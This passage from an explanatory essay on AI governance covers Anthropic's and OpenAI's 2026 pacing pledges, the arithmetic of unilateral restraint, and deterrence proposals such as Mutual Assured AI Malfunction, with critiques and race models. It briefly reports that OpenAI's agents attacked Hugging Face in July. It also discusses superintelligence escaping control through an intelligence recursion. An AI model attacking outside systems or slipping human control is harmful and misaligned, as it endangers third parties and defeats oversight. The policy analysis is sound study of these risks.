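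Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who thinks developers should stop altogether, finds the promise hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models follow once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between one year and a year and a half.

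| Step in 2026 | Can outsiders check it? | Has the company carried it out? | Has a rival matched it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits evaluators | Largely, through METR's reports | Begun in October | OpenAI pledged to, but had no public plan by mid-October |
| OpenAI's August and September pauses | Hardly | Yes, by its own account | Anthropic later delayed a training run, for its own stated reasons |
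| Anthropic delays pretraining | Only through its own documents | In progress until at least January | OpenAI proposed shared limits instead |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | Not yet | Adopted as an experiment | OpenAI proposed shared limits instead |

OpenAI's proposal came a few hours after Amodei's essay. It calls for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, and suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI also decided to publish its own perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Publishing them would be a small first step of the sort Osgood had in mind, if outsiders can find a way to check them.

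### Who was invited?

Amodei's plan does not clearly invite Chinese developers to join. It asks companies in democratic countries to coordinate with one another and leaves dealing with China to governments. He also said that slowing down must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and he backed tighter limits on exports of advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. GRIT lets a country keep its defences while it reaches out, but export controls hold the rival back, and a Chinese reader could reasonably see the whole plan as an attempt to do the same.

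Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's state-run *Global Times* criticized the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. We can't infer from this how DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai would respond to a specific request. An American company could, for instance, offer to publish its results on an agreed safety test and invite a Chinese company to do the same. Each would run the test itself, so neither would have to open its offices or trust the other's evaluators.

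President Trump also rejected the slowdown, so Anthropic's invitation did not have the US government's support. The official US–China talks have since produced plans for an incident channel but not for a slowdown.

### What if nobody follows?

When the least careful actor determines the risk, one company's restraint protects people very little until its rivals match it. Suppose one of the ten developers in the earlier example, each with a 5% yearly risk of causing a disaster, halves its risk. The chance of at least one disaster falls only from 40.1% to 38.6%. If all ten halve their risks, it falls to 22.4%.

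A company that moves first may also reduce risk by making the others more likely to follow. If its step raises the chance that all of them follow by ten percentage points, expected risk falls by another 1.6 points, about as much as the company achieves directly. A bigger effect on the others would matter far more than anything the company does to its own models. Nobody knows how large the effect is, and the 2026 record is too short to measure it.

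Restraint also reduces risk more if the company that goes first is one of the more dangerous ones. In the earlier example of nine careful actors and a reckless one, a first step by the reckless one would reduce the risk most. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, a leading developer, and Amodei has asked every frontier company to behave as if the incident had happened to it.

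But a pause by the leader alone can backfire, because in the race model described earlier it shortens the leader's lead and leaves less room for safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up within about six months of an American pause. By that rough measure, four six-week delays in a row would use up nearly all of the lead. Admitting evaluators takes hardly any time, so a company can do it for years even if rivals don't respond, as Osgood's rules require. It should probably save long pauses until rivals have begun to respond.

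Both companies seem to accept that going first won't be enough. OpenAI argues that shared standards are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Amodei thinks that only a law can ensure widespread compliance, and in his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. A federal law could make one company's practice a rule for all its American rivals, but it couldn't bind a developer in China, or someone who has already downloaded a dangerous model and doesn't care about being trusted.

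## Can deterrence restrain a single actor?

Deterrence means preventing an act by a credible threat that makes it not worth doing. A government can make such a threat even if nobody follows its example. A party that could cause a disaster alone then has to consider how others would respond. Deterrence doesn't need unanimity, because one state may be enough if it can detect the act and is able and willing to respond.

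### When is a threat enough?

Suppose a state would gain G from a dangerous project if nobody interfered, and lose L if somebody did. Let d be the chance that another state detects the project and responds effectively. The state expects

(1 − d) × G − d × L,

which is negative when d is greater than G/(G + L). If G is 10 and L is 20, the project doesn't pay once d exceeds one-third. If the prize is 100 and L is still 20, d must exceed 83%. A state that expects to dominate the world is therefore very hard to deter, unless the response is almost certain or the loss is enormous.

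A response is effective only if several steps all succeed. If a rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project, a 50% chance of being willing to act and an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance of an effective response, d, is only 32%. That is just too low to deter even the state with a prize of 10.

Deterrence is stronger when more states can respond. If three states each have an independent 20% chance of responding effectively, the chance that at least one does is about 49%. Under a unanimity rule, by contrast, each additional party adds another possible veto. But a state that responds bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit, so each state may leave the job to the others.

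More deterrers also raise the chance that one of them attacks a harmless project by mistake. This weakens deterrence, because a state gains less by holding back if others may attack it anyway. If f is the chance of a mistaken attack, a state that holds back loses f × L on average, and deterrence works only if d exceeds (G + f × L)/(G + L). With G at 10, L at 20 and f at 20%, the threshold rises from 33% to 47%.

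### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a form of deterrence already exists between the leading AI powers, and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system and could dominate all other states if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it is finished, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin.

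Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and build their own successors. They write that even a tenfold speed-up could fit a decade of progress into a year.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side launched its nuclear weapons because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to act first rather than to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable arrangement.

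According to Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM is the default because rivals can spy on and disrupt large AI projects fairly easily, and protecting those projects would be slow and very expensive. Responses could range from espionage to sabotage to physical attack, though they think physical attack is probably unnecessary. States wouldn't need a treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

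*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, recommends measures to keep the standoff stable. Each state should make clear what would lead it to take each step of escalation, and should build large data centres far from cities. Rivals should be able to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service, perhaps with the help of AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies. Formal understandings not to fortify data centres would keep both sides vulnerable to attack, as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did. The minimal form of MAIM needs no agreement, but the safer form does, because most of these measures depend on the rival's cooperation.

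### Could a rival see the danger in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. False alarms are a large part of the difficulty. For example, if 50 of a rival's 1,000 big AI projects are dangerous, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of the dangerous projects and 10% of the harmless ones, they would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

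Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. This is a good argument for inspections but a weaker defence of MAIM's threats, because false alarms do more damage when states have promised to act on them.

Critics also say that MAIM lacks a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that inspections would let states set earlier red lines if necessary. They add that a red line needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack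 on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat.

That comparison has a weakness, because everyone can see when the power goes out, while progress in AI may be harder to see. If the share of research done by AI rose from 60% to 80% and then to 95% over three years, a rival might never notice a moment that called for a response. Abecassis writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence assumes there is a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that doing so would hold back more capable AI. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubts that such a level exists. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields.

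The forum critique *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* overstates its case in claiming that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium. Suppose a deterrer loses 2 by watching, which always stops a dangerous project, and loses 40 if a project goes unwatched. The other state gains 10 if it races unwatched and loses 20 if it is caught. If the other state never races, the deterrer has no reason to watch, and if the deterrer never watches, the other state gains by racing. Neither can settle on one fixed choice, but there is an equilibrium in which the deterrer watches one-third of the time and the other state races 5% of the time. Deterrence then makes racing rare but doesn't end it. The deterrer would do better if it could commit itself to watching more than one-third of the time.

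### How much would sabotage cost?

Iskander Rehman and his co-authors at RAND argue that even a credible threat might not stop a determined state, because it would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed. L in the condition above may therefore be very small. If the prize is 100 and a state whose project is sabotaged loses only the 5 it has spent, d must exceed 95%.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept, for the sake of argument, that a rival might race despite the threats, but they think the threats would still slow its project. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods because those would provoke the strongest response. If it fortified its project and refused to negotiate, the others would also learn something about its intentions.

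The length of any delay is uncertain. If a project lost three months out of every six to sabotage, two years of work would take four. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Two past nuclear cases give less reason for confidence. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, set the programme back but didn't end it. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

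Delay also does not always help. In the race model described earlier, sabotaging only the leader would raise the risk of disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more optimistic because it predicts that mutual deterrence will slow both sides.

Another drawback of secret sabotage is that a rival may misread it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, is one of several critiques that compare MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report the pair's objection that a state may not know who attacked it, and answer that the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. But they also say that a state can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't get that warning if it mistakes the attack for a technical fault. It may also mistake a fault for an attack and retaliate for nothing.

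### Would the threats start a war?

Mazarr thinks the basic threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja picture a few enormous data centres that are hard to protect. Who is right depends partly on whether AI projects need one giant cluster or can be spread over hundreds of sites.

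If threats are credible, they may be too dangerous. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. If five suspicious events occurred each year and each had a 2% chance of setting off a conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 10% in a year and 40% over five years. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better security could make things worse, because states that could no longer disrupt a project quietly could only threaten missile strikes.

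Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from bids for dominance, and that threatening to stop one is self-defence. They also expect unstructured attacks if states don't make their threats clear. That argument is persuasive if states already fear a sudden leap to superintelligence. Mazarr says neither side seems to fear one so far. If so, announcing the policy could create the fear it is supposed to manage.

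In his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would first promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also keep up technically, gather intelligence and protect its infrastructure and data centres well enough to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience and defences against AI-enabled weapons, and doesn't try to limit the pace of AI. These strategies conflict with MAIM, which relies on data centres remaining vulnerable. They also do little to stop a reckless project, since they mainly prepare a country to withstand what others build.

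The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited opposing views of MAIM and a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash on the risks of preventive attack.

### Is racing already self-defeating?

Threats would be less necessary if racing were a bad choice anyway. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is. They start from the assumptions of those who want to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

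If an AI system could defeat any army, rivals might go to war to stop its development. Losing control of such a system would also be catastrophic, and its makers would have little time to learn to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country. Both states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, and each should race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The table shows a state's payoffs.

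| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The table in *The Manhattan Trap* swaps the 0 and the 2, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did. The version here fits the paper's own definition.

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would need to be more than 50% sure. Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough because the state doesn't need to be certain. But if racing alone were worth 12, more than mutual restraint, racing would be better however much the state trusted its rival. A government that cares mainly about winning might see the payoffs that way.

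Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker result. He assumes two identical, risk-neutral states, of which the first to deploy artificial general intelligence takes the whole prize, V. Deployment costs I and is safe with probability π. If it goes wrong, both states lose D. The payoffs are

- for the state that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the other state, −(1 − π)D.

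The harm from disaster, D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each state 100. If the prize is 60, the state that deploys first expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50. Both would rather lose 30, so both rush to deploy. States rush to deploy despite expecting a loss for any prize between 20 and 120, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If the disaster would cost 1,000, the range extends from 20 to 1,020. Moral conviction can also widen this region. With the disaster cost back at 100, a state that thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40% should deploy for any prize above zero.

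The result depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the other deploys with probability q, and that nobody loses anything if neither deploys. With a prize of 60 and a disaster that causes a loss of 100, the average loss from waiting is 50q, so a state should wait if q is below 60%. Under these assumptions, a bigger disaster makes restraint easier, because a state facing a loss of 1,000 should wait if q is below 96%.

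Tan recognises that the starting point matters. He contrasts his model of a race already under way with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) at RAND, in which two states choose whether to race at all. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the risk of disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. The two race models in this section therefore differ mainly in what each state expects its rival to do.

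Deterrence can change that expectation, and unlike a shared disaster, it can also impose a loss on the racing state alone. Tan finds that a penalty paid only by the state that deploys an unsafe system would make that state take the disaster into account again. In the example, a penalty of 100 would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 20 to 120. A penalty of 200, twice the cost of the disaster to one state, would raise it to 220, the point at which the two states together would expect to gain. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much money against global ruin. He also proposes sharing the prize, and in this example promising the loser 45% would have the same effect as the penalty of 200.

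### Accidents, strangers and people who fear nothing

A threat can discourage a state from running a risk it knows about, but not from deploying a system it wrongly believes to be safe. In the earlier example of ten actors with a 5% yearly risk each, suppose 3 percentage points of that risk come from knowingly reckless choices and 2 from unforeseen accidents. Deterring every reckless choice would lower the yearly chance of disaster from 40% to 18%, but threats could not lower it further.

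Deterrence also fails if nobody can tell who is responsible. Suppose a group gains 10 if it gets away with an attack and loses 20 if it is caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, it expects to gain 7. Governments can find a giant data centre much more easily than a few people with a downloaded model, so threats work better against building frontier systems than against misusing them.

People who don't fear loss are even harder to deter. If L is zero, only a certain and effective response makes the act pointless, and a person who wants to die in the attack may welcome the response. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM works only among rational actors. For everyone else, they rely on denying access by tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into AI services. These measures can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

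### Can threats lead to an agreement?

Deterrence can weaken a holdout's bargaining position, because refusing to join is less attractive if it invites retaliation. In the earlier bargaining example, the holdout could earn 10 by staying out. If staying out instead gave it a 50% chance of earning 10 and a 50% chance of losing 20, it would lose 5 on average. It would then have reason to join without a large payment.

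An agreement would give deterrence the definite line that MAIM lacks. Scher and colleagues propose limiting training runs to 10²⁴ operations, a line much easier to recognise than the start of an intelligence recursion. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for a treaty whose members would be willing to destroy by airstrike any outsider's data centre that broke the moratorium. Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to come first instead, and to push states towards inspections. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understood the danger, the prospect of conflict might be enough enforcement.

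The threat of attack gives an innocent state a reason to accept inspectors. Suppose it faces a 20% chance of a mistaken attack that would do 20 units of harm, and inspections would lower that chance to 5%. Its expected loss would fall from 4 units to 1, so it should admit inspectors if the resulting loss of secrets would harm it by less than 3 units. Inspections would also help the deterrer by making a dangerous project easier to detect and a false alarm less likely.

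But inspections also show a rival where the data centres are and what is in them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, find that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose a state's weaknesses. An explicit threat to attack makes that exposure more frightening. If inspectors' reports made a successful attack much easier, the state in the example might lose more than 3 by letting inspectors in.

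Threats also conflict with the reassuring first steps that Osgood recommended. He wanted states to keep enough weapons to deter an attack, but a state that practises MAIM reserves the right to attack first. It could soften this by promising never to attack a data centre that admits inspectors. It would give up little by doing so, since inspectors would probably notice a dangerous project, and the promise would give the rival a reason to open its sites. But the rival may not believe a government that has just threatened to sabotage its data centres.
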